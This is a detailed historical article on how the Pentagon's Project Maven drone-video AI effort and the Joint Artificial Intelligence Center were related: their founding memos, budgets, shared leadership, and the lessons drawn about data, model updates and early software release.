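# Project Maven and the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center: how the Pentagon's first two AI organizations were related

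## What Project Maven and the JAIC were

Project Maven and the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) were the US Defense Department's first two organizations for putting modern artificial intelligence into military use, rather than researching it. Maven began in April 2017 as a small team with one urgent job, which was to give analysts software that could pick out objects in the drone video they watched. The JAIC followed in June 2018 with the much broader job of spreading AI through the whole department, for uses ranging from helicopter maintenance to disaster relief.

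Project Maven and the JAIC were separate organizations, with different founding orders, superiors and funding, and Maven was still running when a successor office absorbed the JAIC in 2022. But the same Air Force general, Lt. Gen. John "Jack" Shanahan, directed first Maven and then the JAIC. In Defense One's *Project Maven Overseer Will Lead Pentagon’s New AI Center*, Paul Scharre, a specialist on autonomous weapons, described the JAIC as in many ways "an expansion of what Maven started", which is fair as a description of its ambition.

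### Project Maven

Robert Work, then Deputy Secretary of Defense and the department's second-ranking official, created Maven by memo on 26 April 2017. The title of the memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), includes both of the project's names. In Pentagon usage, a cross-functional team is a small group drawn from several offices to solve one problem outside the usual chains of work. Work wanted one because the department had taken only "tentative steps" with big data and deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks on large collections of examples), and he thought it had to move much faster to keep its advantage over increasingly capable adversaries.

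The first task he gave the team was to automate, or at least assist, the analysis of video from small tactical drones and medium-altitude ones, in support of the campaign against the Islamic State. The military calls this work processing, exploitation and dissemination, which means turning raw footage into something a commander can act on. The team had to organize people to label data, build or buy algorithms, find the computing power to run them, and fit the results into established military programs in 90-day sprints. Work also gave the team a much bigger assignment, which was to consolidate the AI projects scattered across defense intelligence. The charter was still limited to intelligence work and did not cover maintenance, medicine or personnel.

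The Under Secretary for Intelligence oversaw the team and housed its project office, but the team also reported directly to Work, who wanted monthly updates, with the first due five days after he signed the memo. A steering group included senior people from the Joint Staff, the military services and the department's lawyers. Work attached the directorship to an existing job in the intelligence office, Director for Defense Intelligence (Warfighter Support). Shanahan already held that job, so he became Maven's director.

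Analysts had more video than they could handle. In a December article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Allen (2017) reported that a single drone of the relevant kinds produced many terabytes of data a day, and that a team working around the clock could use only a fraction of it. Much of the work consisted of watching screens, counting cars or people, and typing the totals into a slide or spreadsheet. Most of the data was lost without anyone looking at it, although the department had been hiring analysts as fast as it could for years.

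Outside experts had advised the Pentagon to start with a narrow problem that had plenty of data, where mistakes were tolerable and no lives depended on the answer. Counting cars fits that description reasonably well. But Allen pointed out at the time that drone footage can also help determine whether a person is taking part in hostilities and may lawfully be attacked, so the choice was cautious only as long as the software did little more than count.

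Maven used object detection, a branch of computer vision. People first label the objects in archived footage, such as a person, a truck or a type of building. A neural network then adjusts its settings until its outputs match those labels, after which it can propose labels for new footage. According to Allen, Maven's first training sets needed more than 150,000 hand-labeled images. The initial list had 38 classes of object, chosen with the Islamic State in mind, according to the Department of Defense's July 2017 news story *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*.

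The software drew a box around an object on the analyst's screen, classified it and followed it from frame to frame. The team paired it with Minotaur, a Navy and Marine Corps program that calculated the object's coordinates and placed it on a map. Analysts had until then done this step manually, Shanahan explained in Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017). The hope was that one analyst would eventually do the work of two or three. The analyst stayed in charge of the result and corrected the software when it misidentified an object.

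That hope came from Col. Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence officer and the team's chief. Cukor ran the project, though General Shanahan held the title of director and also had a large office to run. The project seems to have been Cukor's idea, too. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on Maven, says that Cukor proposed using AI on drone video and Work asked to see a demonstration. A colleague of Cukor's paid a San Francisco startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified footage. The model could only put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared, but that impressed Work, and his memo followed.

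Cukor said the algorithm itself was a small part of the job, describing it in the 2017 Department of Defense story as about 75 lines of Python code inside a larger container of software and hardware. The rest was labeling, computing power, contracts, and fitting new software into old systems. That may be why the founding team could consist of six people, none of whom, Allen reported, was an expert in AI or even in computer science. Their first task was to find experts, mostly in commercial companies, and put them in touch with the people who watched the video. Government Executive reported that the team had 12 members by the end of the year. Allen put the cost of the whole effort at about $70 million.

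The team met Work's deadline of getting the software into the field by the end of 2017. In early December, less than eight months after the memo, special operations analysts began using Maven's first models on live video from ScanEagle, a small surveillance drone. Shanahan called it "prototype warfare", meaning that nobody should expect too much yet, and the first models made many mistakes.

Accounts differ on where this happened. Government Executive placed it at an undisclosed location in the Middle East, while Kraus, following Manson's book, places it in Somalia. Somalia looks more likely because Manson had hundreds of interviews and eight more years to work with. Government Executive also reported that the team trained the models on video from the Middle East, then found more scrub and fewer buildings in the region where it deployed, which hints at Somalia too.

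Maven soon expanded beyond drone video. By February 2019 the Pentagon was describing a program that also applied AI to captured enemy documents and equipment, underwater and other acoustic signals, overhead infrared sensing and publicly available information, according to *Algorithmic Warfare Cross Functional Team (AWCFT)* (2019), the Office of the Secretary of Defense's budget request for fiscal year 2020. All of these uses were still intelligence work. The request sought $221.2 million for the year and gave Maven its own research and development budget line, 0307588D8Z. Earlier money had come through a different line. Planned spending then dropped to about $45 million a year, so the $221.2 million was a one-year surge to build computing and software that other missions could also use.

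### The JAIC

The JAIC's basic concept, a central AI organization, is older than Maven. GovAI's *JAIC* recounts that in October 2016 the Defense Innovation Board, a new panel of advisers from business, universities and nonprofits, recommended that the Pentagon set up "a centralized, focused, well-resourced organization" for applied research in AI and machine learning. Work signed the Maven memo six months later.

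Defense Secretary Ash Carter at first accepted the advice to invest more in machine learning but spoke only of challenges built around a "virtual center of excellence", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carter to Create Chief Innovation Position*. Deputy Secretary Patrick Shanahan (not the general of the same surname) did not order an actual center until 27 June 2018, in a memo. Work, who had left office by then, welcomed the center in Breaking Defense's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO*, but regretted that it had taken so long and called its initial funding "quite modest".

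Patrick Shanahan placed the JAIC under the department's Chief Information Officer, Dana Deasy, and the center's director was to report directly to Deasy. The JAIC therefore started in a different reporting chain from the intelligence office that ran Maven. Its goals were to get AI into use faster, spread what worked across the department, and coordinate the many separate AI efforts. Much of this work consisted of building shared resources: data, reusable tools, technical standards and a pool of experts. Long-term research remained with the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering.

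The memo also required the services and agencies to coordinate with Deasy on any AI project costing more than $15 million a year. Deasy (2018), in *Department of Defense’s Artificial Intelligence Structure Investments and Applications*, told a House subcommittee that the JAIC would not control how these projects were carried out, or the funding of those that belonged to the services. It could press a service to adopt common tools and proper testing. Breaking Defense read the requirement as oversight of almost all the military's AI work, but in practice the power was weaker. Deasy expected the center's role to grow once it had the resources.

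The JAIC sorted its work into two kinds of project, and the difference matters for Maven's place in the story.

A National Mission Initiative took on a pressing problem that several services shared and none could solve alone. The 2018 memo, as MeriTalk quoted it, called these "large-scale efforts" directed at a cluster of closely related, urgent challenges. Deasy said the JAIC "typically" drove such a project itself, through a cross-functional team that mixed its own staff with specialists on rotation from elsewhere in the department. Jack Shanahan, the JAIC's director, also said "typically" when he repeated the definition to a Senate subcommittee three months later. This wording allowed for a National Mission Initiative that someone else ran, and the first one the memo named was Maven, already under way in the intelligence office.

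A Component Mission Initiative belonged to a single component, the Pentagon's word for a service, command or agency. It addressed a problem specific to that component that AI might solve, and the component was responsible for setting up and running whatever organization the project needed. The JAIC helped the component shape and speed up the project with shared software, cloud computing, advice and industry contacts. *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives* (Shanahan, 2019), the written version of that Senate testimony, also lists "funding support", which Deasy's version did not include.

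The JAIC intended its early National Mission Initiatives to reach well beyond drone video. One used data to predict when parts would fail, starting with the Army's H-60 helicopters, because there was enough maintenance data to train on and the savings would be easy to measure. Another aimed to speed up search and rescue after wildfires and hurricanes. A third looked for intruders on the department's networks.

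Deasy told Congress in December 2018 that the center was "up and running". Its budget grew from $89 million in fiscal year 2019 to $242.5 million in 2020 and $278.2 million in 2021, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal spending for Congress. Under a provision in the defense act for fiscal year 2021, the Pentagon had the center's director report directly to the Deputy Secretary instead of the Chief Information Officer.

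The JAIC held that position only briefly. In December 2021 the Deputy Secretary ordered the creation of a Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), to open on 1 February 2022 and reach full operation by June. The order, attached to the Department of Defense's *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022), made the new office the JAIC's successor and put the department's data and digital-service offices under it. The order did not list Maven among the offices. A senior JAIC official told GAO that, by March 2022, the Pentagon was planning to close the JAIC formally before the fiscal year ended that September.

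| | Project Maven | JAIC |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | Robert Work's memo of 26 April 2017 | Patrick Shanahan's memo of 27 June 2018 |
| Superior | Under Secretary for Intelligence, with a direct line to the Deputy Secretary | Chief Information Officer; later the Deputy Secretary |
| Scope | AI for defense intelligence, beginning with drone video | AI for the whole department |
| Budget | Own research line (0307588D8Z) from fiscal 2020, with $221.2 million requested that year | Center's budget of $242.5 million in fiscal 2020 |

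The budget row compares Maven's request with the JAIC's budget, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Even so, they show that Maven, supposedly a small project, requested nearly as much that year as the JAIC received for its department-wide mission.

### One general, two posts

Jack Shanahan directed Maven from April 2017 to December 2018 and the JAIC from December 2018, with no overlap, according to his official U.S. Air Force biography, *Lieutenant General John N.T. "Jack" Shanahan*. He may have started at the JAIC slightly later, around the new year, because he told the Senate on 12 March 2019 that he had been in the job for "a little over two months". When he left Maven, he also gave up his post in the intelligence office, and with it his place in Maven's chain of command.

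Cukor, the officer who had thought of Maven and ran it from day to day, stayed with it in the intelligence office for almost the whole of the JAIC's existence. Kraus notes that he ran Maven until late 2021, three years after Shanahan had gone to the JAIC. Some less senior staff also moved between the two organizations. Defense One reported that Brendan McCord, who had joined Maven in June 2018, was the JAIC's chief architect by that December.

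## Whether Maven was ever part of the JAIC

The Pentagon listed Maven among the JAIC's projects from the day it ordered the center's creation, and the two organizations later shared technology and a support office. But the JAIC did not command Maven or control its budget.

### Maven on the JAIC's list of projects

In a June 2018 memo published by Breaking Defense, Patrick Shanahan gave Deasy 30 days to list the National Mission Initiatives that would follow Maven, and 90 days to have the JAIC working on them. The JAIC had nothing in use at that point, so Maven may have appealed partly because it gave the JAIC an existing project to start with.

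Military Times went further and reported that the JAIC would take over Maven, but this did not happen, and the intelligence office kept running the project. The report was a sensible reading of the memo at the time, because the JAIC normally ran National Mission Initiatives itself. The article suggested that the Pentagon might be trying to keep Maven going without Google, which was pulling out after protests by its employees.

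Even so, Maven stayed on the list. In December 2018 Deasy gave a House subcommittee four examples of early initiatives, starting with one called Perception. It was meant to make the analysis of surveillance and reconnaissance data faster, more complete and more accurate, and Deasy said that Maven's efforts "will be included here". Jack Shanahan repeated the entry in his written statement to a Senate subcommittee in March 2019, but in the present tense, saying that Maven's efforts "are included here".

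In his spoken testimony that day, however, Shanahan told senators that the JAIC's first two National Mission Initiatives were predictive maintenance and disaster relief, according to the published record of the hearing, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives Within the Department of Defense* (2021). He said that a cyberspace initiative would follow in fiscal year 2020 and that another, aimed at operations against rival powers, was at an early stage. He mentioned Maven several times, but as his previous job and a source of experience. In written answers after the hearing, he again referred to "our initial two" initiatives and counted Maven among the "other DOD-wide AI projects" from which the JAIC was learning.

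The JAIC's budget request from the same month also left out Maven's work. The Defense Information Systems Agency's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC)* (2019) lists the areas in which the center would build AI, including maintenance, personnel recovery, disaster monitoring and cyber defense, but not the analysis of drone video. The request describes Maven as the department's "pathfinder", whose efforts the JAIC would build on.

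There seem to have been two lists, a long one that included Maven and a short one of the projects the JAIC itself was running. "Perception" may have been a heading for all the department's work in that field, whichever office did it. The journalist Tadjdeh reported in *Joint AI Center Linking Services, Industry* (2019) that the JAIC was pursuing perception technology "similar to" Maven's work, which suggests that the center had begun some work of its own alongside Maven.

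### What the two organizations shared

Shanahan told an industry conference that year that he was "very comfortable" with the relationship between Maven and the JAIC, and that "we're helping each other". Tadjdeh also reported him as saying that some of Maven's technology should go into a common product so that other people could use its training data. This was the idea behind the Joint Common Foundation, the JAIC's planned shared platform of data, tools and tested software for AI developers across the department. The center was already reusing some of Maven's tools in its disaster-relief project.

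The closest Maven and the JAIC came to sharing an organization was a small office in Tampa, Florida. When Maven needed help with its data, the Intelligence Systems Support Office in Tampa set up a subunit solely to support Shanahan's team, called the Algorithmic Warfare Provisional Program Activity Office. By the time Shanahan described Maven's early difficulties to Breaking Defense in 2019, the subunit was also helping the JAIC. The JAIC could therefore draw on support that the department had built for Maven, but the arrangement gave neither organization authority over the other.

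The JAIC and Maven also dealt with industry together. In early December 2018, they and the Army Research Lab held an AI event for nearly 400 companies. Deasy, who gave the opening remarks, described it to Congress as a partnership among the three, which suggests that Maven was not part of the JAIC at the time.

### Who controlled Maven and its money

The JAIC's only formal say in other organizations' projects came from the 2018 memo's coordination rule, which applied above a $15 million threshold. The Pentagon was to review the threshold annually, but Maven was far above it. *DoD’s Machine Learning Project Gets 580% Funding Hike in FY 2019 NDAA* (Edwards, 2018) put Maven's fiscal 2019 funding at $93.1 million, nearly six times the $16 million Congress had authorized for the year before.

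As Deasy acknowledged, the rule gave the JAIC no control over other components' projects or their funding. In March 2019, nine months after the memo, Senator Martin Heinrich asked Shanahan whether the coordination was happening. "It's not fully in place yet," he replied, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's record. By his count, the department had 511 projects in fiscal 2018 with AI as their main focus. He wanted to start by finding out what they were for and how much they cost, and said he did not intend "to threaten somebody's budget". For the fiscal 2020 figures, he was relying on other Pentagon offices, which were asking each component what it spent. The JAIC was still compiling a list of the department's AI projects and was in no position to direct the larger ones.

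The budgets are the clearest evidence. When the department drew up the JAIC's request for fiscal 2020, it set up the separate line for Maven instead of putting Maven's money into the center's budget. The Office of the Secretary of Defense said this was needed "to delineate funding designation and mission execution", meaning to make clear which money was Maven's and what it was for. The JAIC's request went in separately, under the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the department's networks.

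| | Project Maven | JAIC |
|---|---|---|
| Budget line for fiscal 2020 | 0307588D8Z, Office of the Secretary of Defense | 0604532K, Defense Information Systems Agency |
| Research request, fiscal 2020 | $221.2 million | $208.8 million |
| Total request, fiscal 2020 | $250 million | $268 million |
| Research forecast for 2021, made in early 2019 | $45.3 million | $34.1 million |
| Fiscal 2021 | $250.1 million requested | $278.2 million budget, as GAO later reported |

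The totals for fiscal 2020 come from Shanahan. Heinrich had asked him in writing to break down a $927 million request for AI, and he divided it among what he called "three major AI programs": the JAIC, Maven and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which had $409 million. Maven's total is higher than its research line because it also includes requests for $20.8 million for operations and $8.2 million for equipment.

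In early 2019 the Pentagon expected Maven's research money to fall by about four-fifths in 2021, which could give the impression that it planned to wind Maven down or hand its work to someone else. The expected cut did not happen. A year later the department asked for $250.1 million for 2021, about the same as its 2020 request of $250.3 million, counted on the same basis. Most of the apparent growth from $221.2 million came from moving Maven into a new pilot account for software, which paid for development, purchases and operations together.

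The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Algorithmic Warfare Cross Functional Teams* (2020), the request for fiscal 2021, attributes the increase to "the Department's realization of the importance of AI" in support of its defense strategy. The same document contains a more concrete clue. Maven had started with video from counterinsurgency campaigns, and the department was now using that investment to detect a conventional army's equipment, such as tanks, artillery, aircraft and missile launchers. The Pentagon now wanted Maven for a possible war with a major power, so it had reason not to cut the program by four-fifths.

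The JAIC's own forecast had also dropped sharply, to exactly $34.134 million in each of the four years after 2020. The identical figures look like placeholders. The department had probably found money for one year of AI work and put off deciding about later years. The forecasts are not evidence of a plan to move Maven's work to the JAIC, because the center would have had even less money to do it with.

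Congress also kept the two apart. The House wanted to cut $50 million from Maven in fiscal 2021, but the final defense authorization bill approved the full request, Defense Daily reported. The forecast then was about $252 million for 2022 and roughly $120 million a year after that. Defense Daily presumed the drop reflected the services taking up Maven's tools themselves.

By the JAIC's own definitions, Maven was in practice closer to a Component Mission Initiative, a project that one part of the department runs with the center's help. But it did not fit that category well either. Shanahan planned to spend about $30 million on six to ten such projects in fiscal 2020, or $3 million to $5 million each, and Maven did not need help on that scale.

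### The arguments over merging them

Neither Deasy nor Shanahan explained in his testimony why Maven stayed in the intelligence office. Officials and legislators made relevant arguments, but most were talking about the Pentagon's AI projects in general.

The obvious reason to merge Maven and the JAIC was to reduce duplication, since both were hiring scarce specialists, buying commercial software and building systems to handle data. Nextgov's *Lawmakers push on AI in draft defense bill* (2019) reported that House members drafting the defense bill for fiscal 2020 were wary of AI projects developing without any connection to one another, and wanted a strategy to reduce duplicate spending in defense intelligence. But their remedy was more reporting, with a briefing on how Maven would fit with other defense intelligence programs and regular reports from the JAIC on how it was coordinating AI across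 the department.

Shanahan also complained that too many AI projects never got beyond the prototype. He told the industry conference that earlier efforts had produced "bespoke solutions", each built for one user, and that nobody was "cross-pollinating from program to program". A single organization might have made it easier to share work between programs. But he was describing the department as a whole, and he did not call for the JAIC to absorb Maven. Maven was a poor example of the problem because analysts were already using its software.

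Maven's labeled images make a better case for a common owner. They were expensive to produce, and a common owner could have offered them to everyone. The savings had limits, because an algorithm trained on one kind of footage often needed retraining for another. Shanahan told Breaking Defense that his team had tried applying algorithms trained on ordinary camera images to infrared images, and that it did not work. More importantly, the JAIC needed access to the data, and it could have that without running the program that produced them. In 2020, the House Subcommittee on Intelligence and Emerging Threats and Capabilities' *FY21 National Defense Authorization Bill* took this approach. It proposed to guarantee the JAIC access to data, treated Maven as outside the center, and called for a GAO review of how the JAIC was synchronizing its work with Maven and other defense intelligence programs.

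Michael Griffin, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, had by contrast expressed doubts about centralizing AI work before the JAIC existed. He told Congress in April 2018 that the department had 592 projects with some form of AI in them, and that he did not think it made sense to roll every one into a central hub, according to Military Times. (His count was higher than Shanahan's, probably because it included projects where AI was only one component.) His objection does not settle whether Maven belonged in the JAIC, since a hub could leave out hundreds of small projects and still take the largest.

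Maven's charter, which covered only intelligence work, was a more specific reason. In 2021, after he had retired, Shanahan said on a podcast by the think tank ITIF that Maven "was all for the intelligence enterprise" and that the JAIC came out of a strong push to take AI well beyond it. He also called himself the former chief executive of "two AI startups" in the department. On this view, the JAIC's purpose was to do for the rest of the department what Maven was doing for intelligence, so absorbing Maven would have added little.

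Handing Maven to the JAIC could also easily have harmed both, because troops were already using Maven in operations and the JAIC was so new. By early 2020, 40 sites across the Army, Navy, Marine Corps and Air Force were using an improved version of Maven's video software, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense. The JAIC had 30 people in March 2019 and would not receive permanent positions until fiscal 2020. Breaking Defense described its first projects as relatively low-risk and away from combat. That risk is probably the best argument for having left Maven alone in 2018 and 2019, although Deasy and Shanahan did not put it to Congress. The argument weakened as the JAIC grew and began planning projects for combat in 2020.

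A similar worry came up when the Pentagon planned a different move for Maven. Cornillie reported in *AI Experts Needed to Lead ‘Project Maven’ Move Within DOD* that a notice to contractors, issued in 2020 or 2021, sought help transferring Maven to the Under Secretary for Intelligence and Security. The notice described the difficulty as moving a "startup-like program into a large, complex organization" without harming what it delivered to its users.

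Cornillie writes that Maven was leaving Washington Headquarters Services, which handles administration for the Pentagon, but Work's memo and Shanahan's testimony both place Maven under the intelligence office from the start. Washington Headquarters Services issued the notice and had contracts with Maven's main support company, so the transfer may have been more about administration than command. The Pentagon wanted Maven closer to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes imagery and map data, and the plan gave the JAIC no part in running it.

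## What the JAIC learned from putting Maven into use

Pentagon leaders called Maven a "pathfinder", meaning a project that should do its own job and also provide lessons for the organization that followed it. Deasy told Congress in December 2018 that Maven had "directly informed" the JAIC's approach and had produced data tools, infrastructure and templates for buying, testing and assessing AI. Shanahan told senators much the same three months later, adding that there was "no substitute for simply embarking on an AI project".

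Most of the evidence about these lessons comes from Shanahan, who ran both organizations and had an interest in presenting Maven as good preparation for the JAIC. But many of his stories are unflattering to Maven, which makes them easier to believe.

### Finding and labeling data

Maven's team had trouble getting data, which they had expected to be the easy part because the military had tens of thousands of hours of drone video from real missions. Shanahan told Breaking Defense that the video was on tapes in storage and that the military threw much of it away after a set time. Staff had to collect the tapes in person.

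Public image collections were a poor substitute. Their pictures were too clean, and a model trained on them failed in smoke, haze, fog or cloud. The team also had too few examples of some things that were common where the drones flew, such as camels. When the software was first deployed to Afghanistan, it could not identify women in full-length burkas because the training data had not included any. Shanahan described this failure to a university class in 2020, according to Blank's *Technology, Innovation, and Modern War*.

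Finding people to label the images was also hard. Maven's footage was sensitive, so only US nationals with security clearances could handle it, whereas a commercial company might send such work abroad. Intelligence analysts helped, but there were never enough of them, so the team had to bring in contractors. Before the contractors saw any video, someone had to remove the most sensitive and graphic parts.

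Shanahan concluded that military data was more like ore than oil, because it needed a lot of refining and one kind could not replace another. He doubted that new data standards would help, because the department already had more than a thousand and did not enforce all of them. He wanted the managers who bought weapons to plan for the data as carefully as for the hardware.

The JAIC partly applied this lesson by starting with helicopter maintenance, where it already had enough data. It later arranged for private vendors to clean and label data for any part of the department, and expected those agreements to be ready in February 2022. In September 2021, the Deputy Secretary gave the JAIC's director authority to obtain and reuse data from across the department.

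None of this had solved the problem by early 2022. Pentagon research officials told GAO that data which offices described as available were typically raw, unlabeled and useless for training. All four defense intelligence agencies that answered a separate GAO survey said secrecy or data-sharing rules hindered their work with the JAIC. The center had understood the difficulty from the start, but other organizations owned the data, and it gained the authority to demand them only months before its successor opened.

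### Keeping the models current

Shanahan told Breaking Defense that users became "cynical and disillusioned" if a Maven model went six months without an update, because they could see that it was not keeping up. The places, weather and objects in front of the camera changed while the model stayed the same, and an enemy might also be trying to fool it. The developers had to gather and label new footage, retrain the model and send out the new version.

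Sources differ on how quickly Maven updated its algorithms. Shanahan told Blank's class that the first updates took four to five months and that later ones sometimes came about every two weeks. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022) reported that the contractors' cycle of development and testing produced an improved algorithm every six months. Shanahan may have been counting small fixes, while the Inspector General counted full new versions. If six months was typical for a real improvement, users were waiting about as long as they were willing to.

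Switching to a different type of camera took more work than refreshing a model. Maven tried to use models trained on ordinary video with infrared footage, and they failed. This makes sense because infrared cameras record heat, so a truck with a warm engine looks quite different in infrared than in daylight video. The JAIC therefore could not expect to reuse Maven's finished models across the department, but it had a better chance of reusing the tools for making them.

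### Reusing Maven for wildfires and hurricanes

The JAIC's disaster-relief project, like Maven, involved searching aerial footage. Deasy said in December 2018 that the JAIC was already applying Maven's lessons and tools to hurricanes and wildfires.

Maven's developers had first trained its software on objects that mattered in the fight against the Islamic State. Unlike a truck, the edge of a fire or flood has no fixed shape and keeps spreading, so a model for disasters needed new footage, labels and training. It also had to work with different landscapes, weather, altitudes, viewing angles and cameras, all of which Breaking Defense listed as reasons for retraining Maven-style software.

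The wildfire case was especially awkward because models trained on clean pictures had failed in smoke, which is present at every wildfire. Infrared cameras see through smoke better, but Maven's ordinary-video models did not work on infrared. The trained models were therefore probably of little use for fires. The JAIC could still reuse the software for organizing and labeling footage, the templates for contracts and tests, and the staff's knowledge of what tended to go wrong. If Cukor was right that the algorithm was a small part of the work, the JAIC could reuse much of what Maven had built.

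The written testimony that Deasy and Shanahan gave Congress includes no figures for the time this saved or for how well the disaster software performed, so the value of the reuse is unknown.

The JAIC later worked on military drone video as well. According to GAO, it committed about $50 million in fiscal 2021 to Smart Sensor, a prototype that would run on the drone and send analysts video of any threats it found. Maven's experience with targets and aerial views was more relevant to this work than it had been to floods.

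### Releasing imperfect software

Shanahan admitted to Breaking Defense that Maven's accuracy was at first about 50-50. Gen. Mike Holmes, head of the Air Force's Air Combat Command, said in August 2019 that he was still not ready to rely on it, more than a year and a half after the first release. In Breaking Defense's *Air Combat Commander Doesn't Trust Project Maven's Artificial Intelligence — Yet* (2019), Holmes compared Maven to a three-year-old with an iPad, sorting pictures into "car" and "not car" while a parent checked the answers. He was more comfortable using AI to predict maintenance, which commercial airlines had already tested well.

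Task & Purpose reported that Holmes had used the same comparison in June 2018 to explain how people taught the software. In 2019, after another year of work on Maven, he used it to explain why he did not trust the software, though he said Maven was improving.

Shanahan replied the following week, in Breaking Defense's *Joint AI Chief*, that Holmes's comments were what he would have expected. He said Maven's users knew they were getting a minimum viable product, the simplest version worth using. The first version had delivered "50 to 60 percent" of the ultimate goal, and the second major version was only then reaching users. Shanahan said special operations troops had been demanding the software despite its faults.

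His "50 to 60 percent" refers to progress toward a goal, not to the share of correct answers, which is what the 50-50 accuracy measures. Neither number separates missed objects from false alarms. An analyst can quickly dismiss a false alarm but may never notice an object that the software missed.

The two generals disagreed less than the headlines suggested. Holmes wanted a person to check the software's answers, and Maven's analysts did. The case for early release depends on whether checking the answers takes less work than watching the video unaided, and that is doubtful for software that is wrong half the time. Shanahan offered no measurements of the time users saved. His evidence was that they wanted the software, and demand from people who use a tool every day is decent evidence that it helps them.

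The JAIC adopted Maven's method and tried it first on maintenance, disaster response and network security, where a mistake was less likely to kill someone. Shanahan also intended to use it for combat projects, and in 2019 he hoped to have first versions of some by about April 2020.

By early 2022, the center's officials had become more cautious. They and the Defense Digital Service, the Pentagon's in-house team of software specialists, warned GAO against rushing out minimum viable products for warfighting, because AI can behave unexpectedly once in use. GAO also cited an Army journal article that defined a minimally viable model much more strictly, as one that already does its job better than a person. Maven's first models would almost certainly have failed that test. The officials were probably right to be cautious, because Maven had a trained analyst between the software and any decision,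 while a faster combat system might leave less time for checking.

### The missing cloud and the Joint Common Foundation

Shanahan said Maven's team could not get enough data or update its models often enough because the Pentagon lacked a department-wide cloud, meaning shared computing and storage that every office could reach. The Pentagon was planning such a cloud under a contract called JEDI, and the JAIC wanted to build its Joint Common Foundation on it so that developers would not each have to set up their own infrastructure.

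The JAIC had about 200 people, including contractors, and could not build everyone's AI. Shanahan told the class that unless the whole department could use what the JAIC made, it would "last for a few years and go away", in Blank's paraphrase. He expected the JAIC to become known for the Foundation as much as for anything else.

Work on the platform began in 2019. In September 2020 it was still an early prototype that the JAIC had released to internal customers (Munoz, *Pentagon fields early version of advanced AI development platform*). The JAIC declared a first version operational in March 2021. Lt. Gen. Michael Groen, the center's next director, said this version could host data and algorithms and had some introductory tools, but did not yet have the secure software-development tools (Breaking Defense, *JAIC's AI Development Platform 'Up And Running'*, 2021).

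The Pentagon canceled JEDI in July 2021. The JAIC was already using Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds, so the platform kept running. But officials told GAO that contract problems, budget problems, and the pandemic had delayed the full version. They had promised a plan with milestones by August 2021 but had not finished it by November.

In July 2021, the JAIC counted only 100 users and seven projects on the platform. The center's inventory that April had found 685 AI projects in the department, not counting secret ones. Four months is a short time to judge a new platform, and interest in it was wider than its use, since 12 of the 39 organizations in GAO's survey named it among their most important joint activities with the JAIC. But Advana, a data platform that had grown out of the Pentagon's finance office, already had at least 20,000 users.

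The department did not plan to require anyone to use the Foundation. JAIC officials hoped that simple tools would attract users, and they did not want to stifle work elsewhere. That was reasonable, but it left the services free to continue with their own systems. The Army had begun one, called Coeus, before work on the Foundation started. In the defense act for fiscal 2022, Congress ordered changes to the program so that commercial AI companies could support it more easily, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2022, Section 227*.

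The Foundation did not last much longer than the JAIC. By January 2023 the Pentagon had merged key parts of it into Advana. In September 2025 the CDAO confirmed to GAO that the department had stopped supporting it and said that users across the department had adopted other tools for the same needs. GAO accepted this and closed its recommendation for a plan, marking the recommendation as implemented.

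Nine years after Maven began, the Pentagon was still struggling to get dependable data into Advana from systems that different offices owned. Advana drew on 437 source systems, according to the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Interface Controls Over the DoW's Advancing Analytics Repository* (2026). MeriTalk reported from the audit that the CDAO had failed to put several required controls on the connections to those systems.

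### Google's withdrawal

The Pentagon also learned from Maven that a company's employees could end its part in a military project. In June 2018 Google announced that it would not seek another Maven contract after its current one expired in 2019. Its employees had reportedly objected to the military using their work for deadly warfare, according to *With Google Out of Maven, DoD Still Wants AI to Sort Surveillance* (2018). The Pentagon continued the work with other vendors.

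Blank counts transparency among the lessons for both sides. Shanahan complained in 2019 that people were too quick to jump to a "killer robot" discussion, and said anyone who watched Maven's systems would see that they were as far from that as could be. He was right that the software fired no weapons, but the footage could still help people decide whom to attack, as Allen had warned, so openness alone would not have answered every objection.

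As JAIC director, Shanahan put a lot of effort into outreach. In an interview with the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, he described regular talks with companies and universities, and a hackathon at the University of Michigan where military mechanics worked with students on aircraft maintenance. In February 2020 the Defense Department published ethical principles for AI, and the JAIC ran a pilot course of more than ten weeks on applying them.

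By early 2022 Google was working with the department again, on AI to help disaster responders and to diagnose cancer, GAO reported. The peaceful subject matter probably did more than openness to bring Google back, because employees who had protested against Maven had little reason to oppose either project.

### What Maven's team wrote down

The Inspector General's 2022 evaluation is the best outside check on the claim that Maven passed its methods on. It covered four contracts and one cooperative agreement, all awarded between September 2018 and February 2020. From October 2020 to October 2021, the evaluators compared contract documents and progress reports with federal purchasing rules. They also interviewed staff at Maven, the Army Research Laboratory and the Army's contracting office.

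The DoD Inspector General found that Maven had managed the contracts well. The team met its contractors and reviewed their finances every week, and it inspected the algorithms' performance in each round of testing. The department's usual procedures did not suit such fast-changing software, so the team had worked out its own but had not formally written them down. The Inspector General warned that the methods could be lost as people left, and that the lessons so far "remain within the AWCFT", the initials of Maven's formal name.

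This appears to conflict with what Deasy and Shanahan had told Congress some three years earlier about Maven's templates for acquisition. Both accounts could be true, since a template for awarding a contract is different from a procedure for supervising one. The evaluators' list of interviews also doesn't include the JAIC, so they could easily have missed unwritten knowledge that Shanahan and others brought from Maven. In GAO's survey, 94 percent of respondents said they worked with at least one partner organization through informal discussions. The JAIC probably learned from Maven mostly in that way, so it would have depended on people who could leave.

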